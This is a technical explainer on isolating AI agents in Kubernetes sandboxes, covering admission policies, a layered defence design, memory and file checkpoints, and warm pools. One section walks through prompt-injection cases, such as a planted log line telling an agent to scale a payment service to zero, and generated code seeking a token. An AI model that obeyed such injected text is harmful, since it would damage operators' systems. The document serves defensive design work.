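The policy is optional, and Kubernetes enforces it only after an administrator applies both the file that defines it and the file that binds it to the cluster. Kata users have to change the runtime rule, and clusters outside GKE need different scheduling rules. When the policy rejects a Sandbox that the controller is creating for a claim, the error appears in the controller's log, so the user who made the claim may not see it.

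The policy checks only Sandbox objects, so someone with permission to create ordinary pods can avoid it. Podala Narasimha recommends also applying Kubernetes' "restricted" Pod Security Standard, which rejects privileged pods and pods that use host namespaces or mount directories from the node. The example policy also does not check whether a Sandbox has network rules. On many clusters, an ordinary pod can reach the metadata server from its own network, although the policy's documentation says that keeping a pod off the node's network effectively blocks that server. The default network policy or a custom rule is therefore still necessary.

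### A layered design without measurements

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper combines controls of this kind in a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The design has seven technical layers: identity; authorisation and admission; execution isolation; network; a gateway for tool calls; data and secrets; and runtime detection. A governance layer adds human approval and spending limits. The table shows the paper's main layers of defence against each of its ten threats.

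| Threat | Main layers |
|---|---|
| An injected instruction changes the agent's goal | Authorisation, gateway, data, governance |
| The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Authorisation, gateway, governance |
| The agent uses its own broad permissions on behalf of a user who has fewer | Identity, authorisation |
| Somebody supplies or alters a malicious tool | Gateway |
| Generated code escapes or reads a token | Isolation, detection |
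| Data or credentials leave the system | Network, data |
| False content enters the agent's long-term memory | Data |
| The agent repeats a harmful action | Gateway, detection, governance |
| One agent impersonates another | Gateway |
| Nobody can trace an action to its source | Identity, gateway, governance |

The evaluation consists of this mapping and four worked attacks. In one, an attacker writes a log line telling the agent to scale a payment service to zero. A separate agent with read-only tools reads the log and passes a summary to the agent that plans actions. If the planning agent still requests zero replicas, the gateway rejects that argument. If the gateway is misconfigured, an admission policy rejects the request at the API server.

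This analysis can show that the design assigns at least two layers to every threat and where each layer should act, but not how often attacks would succeed or how much the controls would slow an agent down.

It also cannot show that the layers work together. In another worked attack, generated code looks for a service account token in a gVisor or Kata sandbox, and the monitoring tool Tetragon kills the process when it opens the token's path. Tetragon watches the node's kernel, but in a Kata pod the guest kernel handles the file request, so Tetragon on the node would not see it. The damage would be small in this case, because the design mounts no token in the sandbox, but one of the promised layers would be missing.

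Podala Narasimha proposes an experiment that could find such gaps by turning off all but one of the controls that should stop an attack and testing whether the remaining one stops it. The paper also proposes injecting instructions into logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then measuring how many attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent completes as each layer is added.

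## Saving and restoring a running sandbox

A suspended Sandbox keeps its volumes but loses its memory. Many agents can resume without that memory, and saving it adds overhead and new ways to fail, so an operator should first check whether files alone are enough.

### When files alone are enough

A system described by Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, deletes idle sandboxes when a machine runs short of memory and rebuilds them when their agents need them. TenonAgent never saves a sandbox's memory. It deletes a sandbox only between two actions, and only under four conditions:

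- A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the record of progress.
- Each action runs as a fresh process, and no later action relies on a process, connection or variable that an earlier one left behind.
- Every lasting change goes into designated directories, and the base image can supply everything else.
- The last action and all its child processes have ended, and the controller has recorded the result.

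Ordinary tasks often break these conditions. Agent-42's background web server, its table in a live Python session and its compiler under /usr would each rule out deletion. A persistent shell would too, if later commands rely on its current directory and variables.

If the conditions hold, the controller stops sending actions, copies the designated directories to durable storage, and writes a recovery record that names the saved files and the base environment. It deletes the sandbox only after all these steps succeed. The order matters because if a later rebuild fails, the original sandbox is gone and the controller can only retry the rebuild.

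Zhang and colleagues ran live agents on SWE-bench, which asks them to fix real bugs in open-source projects, and found that 93.4% of the points between actions met the conditions. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, every point did. The agents used a framework called Mini-SWE-Agent, which starts every command in a fresh shell, so the second condition was easy to meet. An agent built around a Jupyter notebook would seldom meet the conditions.

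### Saving and undoing file changes

Operators can also save files outside the volume without saving memory. gVisor's *Filesystem Snapshots* describes how to do this with gVisor directly. Google's managed service has a `rootfs-only` setting that saves the container's root file system. With this setting, the compiler under /usr would survive a suspension, but the Python table and the web server would be lost. The saved files contain no processor state, so they can move to a different type of machine.

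Restoring a copy of the files can also undo a mistake. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) presents a program that checks each command an agent issues. It runs read-only commands such as `git status` immediately, refuses destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`, and copies the workspace before running anything else. If the command ends with an error, the program restores the copy.

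In tests on a 250 MB Python project, all 20 rollbacks succeeded and the program blocked all 20 destructive commands. Installing a package took an average of 6.51 seconds with the program and 4.69 without it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply 39%. Most of the overhead comes from copying, so at the same copying speed a 10 GB workspace would add more than a minute to every risky command.

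Error codes also don't reliably show whether a command did harm. If a command deletes the wrong directory but exits normally, the program counts it as a success and discards the saved copy. A rollback does not restore running processes or recall a sent email, either.

### What a memory checkpoint involves

An agent that needs its running processes back requires a memory checkpoint. The platform creates and uses one in five steps:

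1. It pauses every process in the sandbox so that nothing changes during the copy.
2. It saves the contents of memory, the processor registers of each thread, and the kernel's records of process IDs, open files, pipes and sockets.
3. It records the file changes as they stood at the same moment.
4. It stores the result, on another machine if the checkpoint has to outlive the node, and stops the original or lets it continue.
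5. On a node with a compatible processor and software, it rebuilds the processes, reconnects them to their files and lets each thread continue from its next instruction.

When a sandbox is restored, its files and memory must match. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that rolling back only the files leaves the process with data in memory that is no longer on disk, while rolling back only the memory leaves it working on files that have changed since that memory was saved. The manual for CRIU, a Linux checkpointing tool, calls it "pretty dangerous" to leave processes running after a checkpoint, because they may delete a file that the saved copy needs.

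### Checkpoints at three levels

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) works on ordinary Linux processes. The records in step 2 are held in the node's kernel, so CRIU has to extract them process by process and later recreate them in another kernel. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists some unusual types of socket and processes with a debugger attached. A debugger prevents checkpointing because CRIU needs the same kernel interface.

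CRIU also needs extra privileges on the node. NVIDIA's *Snapshot* describes an experimental tool that uses CRIU to start GPU applications faster on Kubernetes. The tool runs a privileged pod to do this, which adds another target for any hostile code on the cluster.

With gVisor, the Sentry keeps the process table, open files and sockets in its own memory, so it can save them without the node kernel's help. The machine that restores the sandbox still needs a matching processor, because a program may have checked at start-up which instructions it can use and would crash if one were missing. Hwang (2024), in *Cross-Host Checkpoint Incompatibility Taxonomy*, raised this on gVisor's mailing list on behalf of a platform that runs untrusted code. The developer Ayush Ranjan confirmed that gVisor could not restore across machines with different processor features. Ranjan suggested letting users restrict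 programs to a common set of features, but gVisor would first have to add that option.

A microVM snapshot saves the guest's whole memory and its virtual devices. Debuggers and unusual sockets cause no difficulty because the saved memory includes the guest kernel that manages them. The snapshot is large because it also includes that kernel and its file cache. A Firecracker snapshot doesn't include the disk, so the platform has to save the disk separately and coordinate the two.

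Dong and colleagues timed several of these approaches on the same coding tasks. Their tests included E2B and CubeSandbox, an open-source microVM runtime from Tencent. Both systems save files and memory together.

| | CRIU | gVisor | MicroVM snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | A tree of processes and the node kernel's records about them | All processes in the sandbox and the Sentry's records about them | The guest's memory, including its kernel, and its virtual devices |
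| File changes | Separate copy needed | Can include the root file system and temporary volumes | Separate disk snapshot needed |
| Main difficulty | Privileges on the node, and processes that CRIU can't save | Matching processor features and gVisor version | Amount of memory to save |
| Mean time to save and restore | 568 and 610 ms, including file copies | Not part of the test | E2B: 1,072 and 425 ms; CubeSandbox: 840 and 644 ms |

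CubeSandbox spent 84% of its save time on the memory snapshot. Both products spent more than half of their restore time waiting for the agent in the resumed guest to respond.

### Connections, clocks and devices

A checkpoint saves only the sandbox's end of an external network connection. The program at the other end keeps running and may close the connection long before the sandbox is restored. According to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*, a restored pod gets a new IP address and its external connections close, while listening sockets and connections inside the pod keep working. A restored Python session can therefore keep using a database in its own pod but must reconnect to one elsewhere.

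Firecracker's documentation warns of packet loss and does not guarantee that network connections survive a restore. CRIU can save an established TCP connection, and runc offers this through `--tcp-established`, but it rarely helps on Kubernetes because the replacement pod has a different address. gVisor's *checkpoint restore* explains that if a sandbox uses the node's network directly, gVisor cannot save its sockets and instead recreates the listening ones during the restore.

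When a sandbox resumes, its clock jumps to the current time. If an agent is suspended on Friday and resumed on Monday, its login tokens may have expired and a ten-minute calculation may appear to have taken three days.

Some values should be replaced after a restore. If an operator starts five sandboxes from one snapshot, all five continue from the same random number generator state and can produce the same random experiment names. Google Cloud tells developers to reset such values and to recreate encryption keys made before the snapshot. A restored program also still holds its old environment variables in memory. gVisor puts the new ones in a file, `/proc/gvisor/spec_environ`, which the program has to read.

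To save a GPU's state, NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool first copies it into the process's ordinary memory, so the pod's memory limit must leave room for that copy. Google's service supports neither Google's TPU accelerators nor GPUs that several pods share through NVIDIA's Multi-Instance feature.

### GKE Pod snapshots, from trigger to restored pod

GKE's Pod snapshots use gVisor's checkpoints. With Agent Sandbox they need GKE 1.35.3-gke.1234000 or later, and they do not work with microVMs. An administrator first creates two objects. A PodSnapshotStorageConfig names a Cloud Storage bucket, and a PodSnapshotPolicy selects pods by label and sets the rules for saving them. By default the pod's service account also needs permission to use the bucket. Agent-42 then goes through these steps:

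1. A program creates a PodSnapshotManualTrigger object that names the agent's pod. Under a different policy setting, code inside the sandbox can start the process itself by writing `1` to `/proc/gvisor/checkpoint`.
2. GKE pauses the pod and captures its memory, threads, registers and open files. It also captures changes to the container's root file system and temporary volumes, but not persistent volume claims.
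3. GKE uploads the result to the bucket. A PodSnapshot object represents it and becomes Ready when GKE can restore from it.
4. The program sets `operatingMode` to `Suspended`, and the Sandbox controller deletes the pod.
5. When the user returns, the program sets the field to `Running`. The controller creates a new pod, and GKE looks for the latest snapshot that matches it.
6. gVisor restores its own kernel, which typically takes a few seconds, and the agent's code resumes at once. The rest of the memory loads in the background. If the code touches a page that has not arrived, gVisor pauses that thread and fetches the page ahead of the others.

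If the program suspends the Sandbox before the snapshot is Ready, the agent starts from scratch when it resumes. The pod still starts normally, so this is easy to miss. The Python client in Google Cloud's *Trigger Agent Sandbox snapshots from inside a cluster* can take the snapshot as part of suspending the Sandbox. Its response to a resume request shows whether GKE restored a snapshot.

Agent-42 has a second problem because its workspace is on a volume claim. By default, the pod keeps running after the snapshot and can still write to the volume. Even the deletion in step 4 can cause writes, since Kubernetes first signals programs to shut down, and many then remove their temporary files. The saved memory may then no longer match the disk, and the restore can fail. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Pod snapshots* recommends setting `postCheckpoint` to `stop` for pods with volume claims, so that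 the processes end as soon as GKE has saved them. Google Cloud's main guide for Agent Sandbox uses `resume`, which is harmless in its example because the pod has no volume claim, but would expose agent-42 to this mismatch.

Snapshots can also leave out files without warning. Some container images declare their own volumes, such as `/git` in `alpine/git`, and GKE does not save the contents of those volumes. If an operator mounts a ConfigMap (a Kubernetes object that holds settings) over a directory, GKE skips that whole directory.

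A new pod matches a snapshot only if its image, commands, volumes and security settings are the same. The node must also have the same machine series, processor features and gVisor version. The user therefore loses the saved session when agent-42's image is updated to fix a security hole, or when a node upgrade changes the gVisor version. Agents on such a platform should still write important results to files.

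Processor mismatches can arise within a single cluster. GKE's low-cost E2 machines mix Intel and AMD processors, so full snapshots don't support them. In a regional cluster, nodes in different zones may also have different processor generations, and restoring a snapshot in the wrong zone fails with an error. Google Cloud advises setting a minimum CPU platform for the whole cluster.

Google Cloud's *Trigger a Pod snapshot* describes how to delete snapshots that no pod has used for a set time, such as seven days. A user who returns after the deletion still has the files on the volume but loses the running session. The snapshot policy should also group snapshots by Sandbox, because GKE could otherwise restore one agent from a snapshot of another agent's memory.

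Google said at the launch that Pod snapshots cut start-up times by 80% in some cases, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The faster start matters most for programs that load a lot of data at start-up, such as model servers. Google Cloud says that programs that already start quickly will generally not benefit. For most agents, snapshots are mainly useful for keeping the session.

### DeltaBox: going back in milliseconds

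Some agents require their sandbox to be restored far more often than a returning user would. In tree search, an agent tries several continuations of a task, scores them, and returns to an earlier state to try again. Each return requires restoring the files and processes exactly as they were.

Dong and colleagues found that, on average, only 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the files change between two steps of such a search. DeltaBox, which they first published in May 2026, avoids copying the unchanged data. It relies on fork, the Linux system call that duplicates a process. The original and the duplicate share memory pages, and Linux copies a page only when one of them writes to it.

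After each action, while the agent waits for its model to respond, DeltaBox forks the agent's process, freezes the copy and keeps it as a template. It also freezes the current layer of changed files and places an empty layer on top for later changes. In the background, CRIU writes the changed memory to disk as a fallback. To return to this checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches back to the old file layers and forks the template. The new process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint.

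Fork copies only the thread that calls it, so an agent with background network threads would break. DeltaBox therefore moves the model connections into a separate proxy process. If other threads or child processes are still running at a checkpoint, DeltaBox skips the template and uses CRIU.

The tests used recorded searches on SWE-bench tasks. Each search had 30 rounds and averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. DeltaBox ran in a Firecracker microVM with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds, all of it during the wait for the model. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds from a template and 9.29 milliseconds with the CRIU fallback. The slowest alternative, which copied the files back and reran every earlier command, took 14.2 seconds.

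In a second test, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time that 12 complete searches spent on model calls and actions. E2B added 64 to 86%, and CubeSandbox added 74 to 104%. The recorded searches came from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model. A slower model would reduce all these percentages, because waiting for the model would take up more of the total time.

DeltaBox also suits reinforcement learning, where a model learns from many attempts that start in the same state. It created up to 64 copies of a prepared sandbox 10.4 to 24.7 times as fast as the two products. By the paper's estimate, GPUs in a synchronous training run would be busy 95 to 97% of the time with DeltaBox, compared with 66 to 67% with E2B.

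The comparison partly reflects DeltaBox's weaker separation between branches of a search. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each branch its own virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox's branches share one guest kernel. If code in one branch took over that kernel, it could corrupt all the others. That risk may be acceptable when every branch belongs to the same task and user, but not when branches belong to different customers. DeltaBox also restores only the files in the task's repository, so changes elsewhere in the guest remain after a restore.

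Templates also take up memory. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, so DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete those the search can no longer reach. DeltaBox cannot undo what an agent did in other systems. A repeated payment, as in Fussell's example, becomes more likely here because a search may return to a point before the payment several times.

### TimeTravelContainer: copying a live gVisor container

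DeltaBox needs a modified kernel module, which many operators can't install. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends gVisor instead. This runtime, from NVIDIA, copies an entire running container, including all its processes and threads, and needs neither root access nor hardware virtualisation. This is possible because the Sentry's records are ordinary data in one program. The copies share each memory page until one of them writes to it, as with fork.

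The tests used chip design tools, which hold large amounts of data in memory. In the first, an agent needed a second copy of a session in Innovus, a commercial layout program. Saving the session to disk with Innovus's own save function and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds for a smaller design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one. TimeTravelContainer took 1.03 and 3.01 seconds. The 84-fold gain on the smaller design is relative to that save function, so it does not show how TimeTravelContainer compares with a microVM snapshot or gVisor's ordinary checkpoint.

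Sharing also saved memory, though less as the copies diverged. Six copies of the smaller session needed 7.5 GB instead of 25.1 GB at first, and 12.2 GB instead of 27.9 GB after each had made its own edits. For the larger design, the final saving was 34%.

The second test involved repairing rule violations in chip layouts with KLayout, which the usual workflow restarts for every attempt. Ten attempts on the largest design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7. Seven small designs ran about twice as fast. A single attempt on the largest design was 173 times as fast, but that figure excludes the time to prepare the first session, which takes about as long as one ordinary attempt.

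Guo and colleagues replayed fixed tool commands without a model, so the gains would be smaller with a live agent. In the Innovus workflow, routing the chip's wires takes up most of the running time, so faster copying would hardly shorten the whole task.

TimeTravelContainer can either pause or "dehydrate" an idle copy. Pausing frees the processor but keeps the copy's memory. Dehydrating writes the copy's unshared memory pages to disk and frees them, and a later restart loads them on demand, much as GKE does. An operator with many idle agents needs something like dehydration, and has to decide how long an agent should be idle before dehydrating it.

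### How long an agent should be idle before suspension

The time to restore an agent is roughly the number of bytes it must load divided by the read bandwidth, plus a fixed overhead. As an example, assume that agent-42's snapshot holds 2 GiB, the node reads 500 MiB a second from storage, and starting the pod and gVisor's kernel takes 3 seconds. Loading the whole snapshot then takes 4.1 seconds, and the full restore takes 7.1 seconds.

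If the agent's first reply needs only a tenth of the memory, background loading cuts the wait to about 3.4 seconds. Most of that wait is overhead, so faster storage would barely shorten it. In practice, background loading saves less time than this, because fetching scattered pages on demand is slower than reading one large file.

If 50 agents resume on the same node at once, they share the bandwidth, so each gets 10 MiB a second and a full load takes almost three and a half minutes. Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar limit. Their workload finished soonest when TenonAgent started or stopped at most two sandboxes at a time, and allowing more at once led to delays and timeouts.

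For the cost of suspension, assume the following prices and times:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Reservation for one core and 4 GiB | $0.05 an hour |
| Time to save and restore, with the reservation still in place | 10 + 7 seconds |
| Storage requests for one save and restore | $0.0001 |
| Storage for the snapshot | $0.00006 an hour |

The 17 seconds of reservation cost about $0.00024, bringing the total for one save and restore to $0.00034. Dividing that total by the difference between the hourly prices of the reservation and the storage gives a break-even idle time of about 24 seconds. Suspending is cheaper for longer idle periods if another pod uses the freed capacity or the operator can remove a node.

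This leaves out the user's time. If the operator values a 7-second wait at one cent, the cost per suspension rises to $0.01034 and the break-even time to about 12 minutes. The value of the wait therefore affects the break-even time far more than the price of storage does, and the operator can suspend an agent working unattended overnight much sooner than one in a conversation.

TenonAgent's results include measurements for the less resource-intensive method, rebuilding from files. On SWE-bench, TenonAgent deleted sandboxes an average of 396.8 times per run, which freed 33.6 GiB and took 805 seconds in total, or about 87 MiB and 2 seconds per deletion. On ScienceAgentBench, each deletion freed 71 MiB and took 4.3 seconds. The healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* waited 0.5 to 3 seconds for each model response, so deleting a sandbox during every wait would often take longer than the wait.

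A fixed price for memory also understates its value when a machine is running out of it. TenonAgent normally keeps idle sandboxes while memory is plentiful and deletes them when memory runs short. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, turning off deletion raised the median task time from 522 to 1,103 seconds and caused two out-of-memory failures.

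## Keeping sandboxes ready so that agents do not wait

A new agent has no saved session to restore, so its first request must wait for a cold start. Agent Sandbox can avoid most of this wait by starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them, but the operator then pays for idle memory and has less freedom to customise each sandbox.

### Where a cold start spends its time

A cold start has six stages, and the slowest depends on what the cluster already has in place:

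1. **API writes.** A client creates an object, and controllers respond by creating a Sandbox and then a pod. Each write takes milliseconds on a quiet cluster.
2. **Scheduling.** Kubernetes quickly picks a node if one has room. Otherwise the cloud provider has to create a machine. Yablonka and Kurdej (2026), in *Introducing the GKE standby buffer*, report a Google test in which pods on a cluster without spare nodes waited 4 to 6 minutes during a surge.
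3. **Volume attachment.** A network disk adds several seconds.
4. **Image download.** A node that already holds the image skips this stage. With images of several gigabytes it can take longer than the rest of the start. In evaluations that use hundreds of different images for one task each, downloads take up most of the running time, according to Agent Sandbox's guide to reinforcement learning.
5. **Runtime start.** In the *Goldilocks Isolation* tests, a virtual machine added more than a second here.
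6. **Program start.** The agent's own software has to load before it can answer.

A sandbox's start time on an empty node is a poor predictor of its start time on a crowded one. Agent Sandbox's developers timed sandboxes that run the Chrome browser, creating one a second on a node with 120 GB of memory. With 256 sandboxes, a sandbox was ready after an average of 1.62 seconds, and Chrome responded after 2.75 seconds. With 512, Chrome responded after an average of 97.5 seconds, because the node was running out of memory and had to reread program files from a slow disk.

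A warm pool completes all six stages before the request arrives. The caller then waits only for the API writes that assign a sandbox.

### Template, pool and claim

Three resources divide the work. An administrator writes a SandboxTemplate, which describes the pod, and a SandboxWarmPool, which sets how many copies to keep ready. A user or program creates a SandboxClaim to get one:

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
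kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: python-agent
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      containers:
      - name: agent
        image: registry.example.com/agent:1.0
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxWarmPool
metadata:
  name: python-pool
spec:
  replicas: 20
  sandboxTemplateRef:
    name: python-agent
---
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
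kind: SandboxClaim
metadata:
  name: alice-session
spec:
  warmPoolRef:
    name: python-pool
```

The pool controller first creates 20 Sandboxes from the template and waits for their pods to start. When Alice's claim arrives, the following happens:

1. The claim controller checks that the template allows everything the claim asks for, and picks a ready Sandbox from the pool.
2. It transfers ownership of that Sandbox from the pool to the claim. From then on, the pool no longer manages or replaces it.
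3. It copies the Sandbox's name and IP addresses into the claim's status and marks the claim as ready.
4. The pool controller finds only 19 Sandboxes left and creates another.

If the pool is empty, the controller creates a Sandbox from the template and the caller waits for a cold start. Google's managed version still serves the older v1alpha1 API, in which a claim names a template instead of a pool.

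The adopted Sandbox keeps the name it had in the pool, such as python-pool-b8g4w. Clients that want a predictable name have to look up the claim, alice-session, and read the Sandbox's name from the claim's status.

A claim also expires differently from a directly created Sandbox. When a claim reaches its shutdown time, the controller deletes the Sandbox even under `Retain` and keeps only the claim object as a record, according to Agent Sandbox's API reference. Deleting the Sandbox also deletes its own volume claims, so `Retain` on a claim does not preserve the user's files.

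### Personalised or fast

A warm pod starts before it is assigned to a claim. Kubernetes fixes a container's environment variables when it creates the pod, and it cannot attach another persistent volume to a running pod. A claim that sets environment variables or adds a persistent volume therefore needs a cold start, even if warm pods are available. By default, the template forbids both settings and the controller rejects such a claim, so an administrator has to allow them explicitly. A claim can still add approved labels and annotations to a warm pod.

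The usual way around the restriction is late binding, which means sending a user's details to the pod after it has been claimed. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* shows this with Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the model loop and the customer's cluster can run the tools. A dispatcher on the cluster takes a job from Anthropic's queue, claims a warm sandbox and sends the session's ID to a small web server in the pod. The pod starts its worker program only after receiving the ID. The template mounts shared storage at a fixed path for the worker's results, and the pod links its output directory to a subfolder for that session.

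Late binding works for anything a program can fetch or receive after it starts, such as a Git repository or a short-lived access token. But a secret in the template is the same for every user of the pool.

Files are harder to prepare in advance. A template can include volume claims, so that each warm sandbox comes with its own empty disk, but the operator pays for those disks while they wait. An empty disk suits a new user, but a returning user already has a disk, and the operator cannot attach it to a warm pod in the normal way.

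The workaround of having a privileged program on each node mount the user's folder from shared storage keeps the fast start but complicates shutdown, because Kubernetes does not know about the extra mount. Agent Sandbox's *Dynamic Storage Late-Binding for GKE Sandbox Warm Pools* warns that deleting the pod too early can leave it stuck, because the kubelet cannot remove a directory that is still in use. To prevent this, the example adds finalizers to both the claim and the pod. These markers stop Kubernetes from deleting an object until they are removed, so the operator has to write a controller that unmounts the folder and then removes them. For an agent whose user returns once a day, waiting several seconds for an ordinary disk is probably the better choice.

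A warm pool does not speed up resuming a suspended Sandbox either. Setting agent-42 back to `Running` creates a new pod for that Sandbox, even if the pool has pods ready.

### How fast claims and refills can go

The most often quoted figures come from Google's May 2026 launch announcement, in which Royal and Hockin reported that warm pools on GKE could allocate 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, with 90% of allocations completed within 200 milliseconds. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. The announcement gives no pool size, runtime or test duration, and for the slowest 10% of allocations it gives only an upper limit of one second.

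It also does not specify which interval the 200 milliseconds cover. Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* describes two ways to time a claim. The first starts when the API server receives the request and needs an extra component to record that moment. The second starts when the controller first sees the stored claim and needs no additional software, but it leaves out the time the request spends in the API server. The measured time can therefore be short even when users wait a long time.

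Allocating a sandbox takes one that is already running, but replacing it means starting a new one. According to the same guide, a single pool can replace at most roughly 70 to 85 sandboxes a second on a sustained basis. At 300 claims a second, one pool would lose more than 200 sandboxes a second and eventually run out. The maintainers recommend splitting a pool if it receives more than about 30 claims a second for long periods or holds more than 500 to 1,000 sandboxes. Each claim names one pool, so the software that creates claims has to spread them across the pools.

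### Why the API server becomes the bottleneck

Controllers, the scheduler and the kubelets communicate by writing objects to the API server, which stores them in a database called etcd and notifies the programs that are watching. Each claim needs writes to create it, transfer the Sandbox, update its pod and report that the claim is ready. Replacing the claimed Sandbox needs more writes to create a new Sandbox and pod, assign the pod to a node and update their status several times. If each claim takes about ten writes in total, Google's rate would mean about 3,000 writes a second.

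Refilling the pool can slow down the claims that triggered it. By default, the controller creates up to 300 sandboxes in one batch. The writes that create them compete with users' claims and can delay the notifications the controller uses to track which sandboxes exist. The controller waits for those notifications before creating more, so a burst of refilling can stop further refilling and leave the pool empty.

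Adding controller workers helps only if the controller is the slow part. The Agent Sandbox guide suggests 200 workers for Sandboxes and 150 for claims on busy clusters, and warns that 1,000 or more can increase delays because more workers try to change the same object at once. The API server accepts only one of these changes, and the other workers have to retry. The guide also suggests ways to reduce or spread out the load, such as limiting refills to 100 sandboxes a second per pool, using a separate connection for notifications and turning off event records.

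An operator can also give claims priority. Kubernetes has a feature named API Priority and Fairness, which sorts requests into groups and reserves part of the API server's capacity for each. Normally, the Agent Sandbox controller's requests share a group with those of many other programs. Agent Sandbox supplies an optional configuration that separates them:

- A critical group contains the writes that turn a claim into a ready sandbox.
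- A bulk group contains refilling, notifications and the controller's other work.
- Event records stay in the shared group, where losing some does little harm.

With these groups, a large refill or another team's busy program can't take all the capacity that claims need. The maintainers recommend reserving at least twice the measured peak capacity used by claims. In their comparison of a cluster with and without the configuration, request times did not change when nothing else competed for the API server. Priorities decide which requests wait when the server is busy, so if claims go first for long enough, refills fall behind and the pool still empties.

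### How large a pool needs to be

Suppose 300 claims arrive each second for 5 seconds, 1,500 in all. If a replacement sandbox takes 5 seconds or longer to start, none will be ready in time, so the pool needs 1,500 ready sandboxes.

If replacements start faster and refilling keeps up with the claims, the pool only has to cover the claims made before the first replacements are ready. Its size is then the claim rate multiplied by the replacement time. At 300 claims per second, that is 600 sandboxes if a replacement takes 2 seconds, or 300 if it takes 1 second. Agent Sandbox's *SandboxWarmPool Scale-to-Zero with KEDA on GKE* gives the same rule for steady traffic and notes that this is a reason to shorten the start, for example by downloading images to the nodes in advance.

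A single pool can't refill at 300 a second, however. If it refills at its limit of 70 a second and each replacement takes 2 seconds, it gains only 210 sandboxes in the last 3 seconds of the burst, so it must start with 1,290. Five pools that each receive 60 claims a second stay below that limit and need 600 sandboxes in total. This assumes that the API server can handle all five refilling at once, but the limit was measured for only one pool.

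The table also estimates the memory that each option holds while idle. The lower estimate uses 250 MiB per sandbox, the top of the range that Agent Sandbox's developers measured for Chrome. The higher estimate uses 4 GiB, the amount recommended for each Kata sandbox in *Agent Sandboxes*, a planning guide from the software vendor Unique.

| Time to start a replacement | Pools | Ready sandboxes needed | Idle memory at 250 MiB each | Idle memory at 4 GiB each |
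|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds or more | Any number | 1,500 | 366 GiB | 6,000 GiB |
| 2 seconds | One | 1,290 | 315 GiB | 5,160 GiB |
| 2 seconds | Five | 600 | 146 GiB | 2,400 GiB |
| 1 second | Five | 300 | 73 GiB | 1,200 GiB |

Faster starts save little memory with one pool but more than half the memory with five. These sizes are minimums, because any unevenness between the pools or a slow start on one node would leave some callers waiting.

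The cluster also needs room for the sandboxes that users have claimed, because 1,500 of them are still running while the pool refills after the burst. A pool of 1,500 therefore needs space for 3,000 sandboxes, and the five smaller pools need space for 2,100. Without that space, replacements wait minutes for new machines. Even with enough space, one pool of 1,500 takes at least 18 to 21 seconds to refill, and it would be partly empty if a second burst came in that time.

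GKE's standby buffers reduce the cost of keeping this space. Google starts extra nodes, lets them download images and then suspends them, so the customer pays only for their disks and IP addresses. A suspended node resumes in around 30 seconds. Yablonka and Kurdej say that in Google's tests these buffers gave sub-second scheduling for Agent Sandbox and cost up to 90% less than keeping all the capacity running. Standby nodes resume too slowly for the 5-second burst, so the warm pool still has to absorb it, but they can provide room to refill the pool.

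Keeping sandboxes ready reduces how many agents fit on a node. In another test, Google Cloud fitted 133 copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on one node when it used warm pools to start them in under a second. It ran 274 on the same node when it accepted start-up times of up to five seconds and relied more on suspending idle agents.

### Letting the pool size follow demand

An autoscaler can grow the pool as claims arrive, but too slowly for a short burst. Agent Sandbox's *SandboxWarmPool Scaling with HPA (GKE Specific)* includes a log in which Kubernetes' standard autoscaler grew the pool from 10 sandboxes to the maximum of 100 in the 76 seconds after the first claims appeared in the measurements.

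The log also shows signs of a configuration mistake. Claims arrived at only about one a second, so the full pool held enough sandboxes for about 100 seconds of claims. The KEDA guide explains how this can happen. In one mode, the autoscaler multiplies the current pool size by the ratio of the claim rate to a target. Adding sandboxes does not slow the claims, so the ratio stays above one and the pool keeps growing to its maximum. In the other mode, the autoscaler divides the claim rate by the target. With the example's target of 0.5, that gives only two sandboxes, so the pool would have stayed at its configured minimum of 10.

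KEDA, an add-on autoscaler, can also shrink an unused pool to zero, which the standard autoscaler normally can't. When the next burst of requests arrives, the empty pool takes one or two minutes to reach full size, and callers may get cold starts until then.

A batch job needs no forecast, because its operator controls how many tasks run at once. Agent Sandbox gives an example with 100 tasks spread over eight images. Preparing a sandbox for nearly every task would keep 92 pods ready, but 32 are enough if only 32 tasks run at once.

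### Old sandboxes in a new pool

When an administrator fixes a security hole by changing the image in the template, sandboxes already waiting in the pool keep the old image under the default update strategy, `OnReplenish`. The controller replaces a waiting sandbox only after someone claims or deletes it, so the next users may still receive vulnerable sandboxes and keep them for as long as their sessions last. At five claims a day, a pool of 100 takes at least 20 days to clear its old sandboxes.

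The alternative, `Recreate`, deletes all outdated sandboxes in the pool as soon as the template changes. Users who arrive before the pool has refilled get cold starts. An administrator can avoid these cold starts by creating a second pool from a corrected template, waiting for it to fill, sending new claims there and deleting the old pool. Neither strategy replaces sandboxes that users have already claimed, so the administrator has to restart or end those sessions separately.

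The pool's status doesn't show how far an update has progressed. Its `observedGeneration` field tracks changes to the pool object, so editing the template does not affect it. After a security fix, the administrator should compare the images of the running pods with those in the template.

### The right sandbox for the right user

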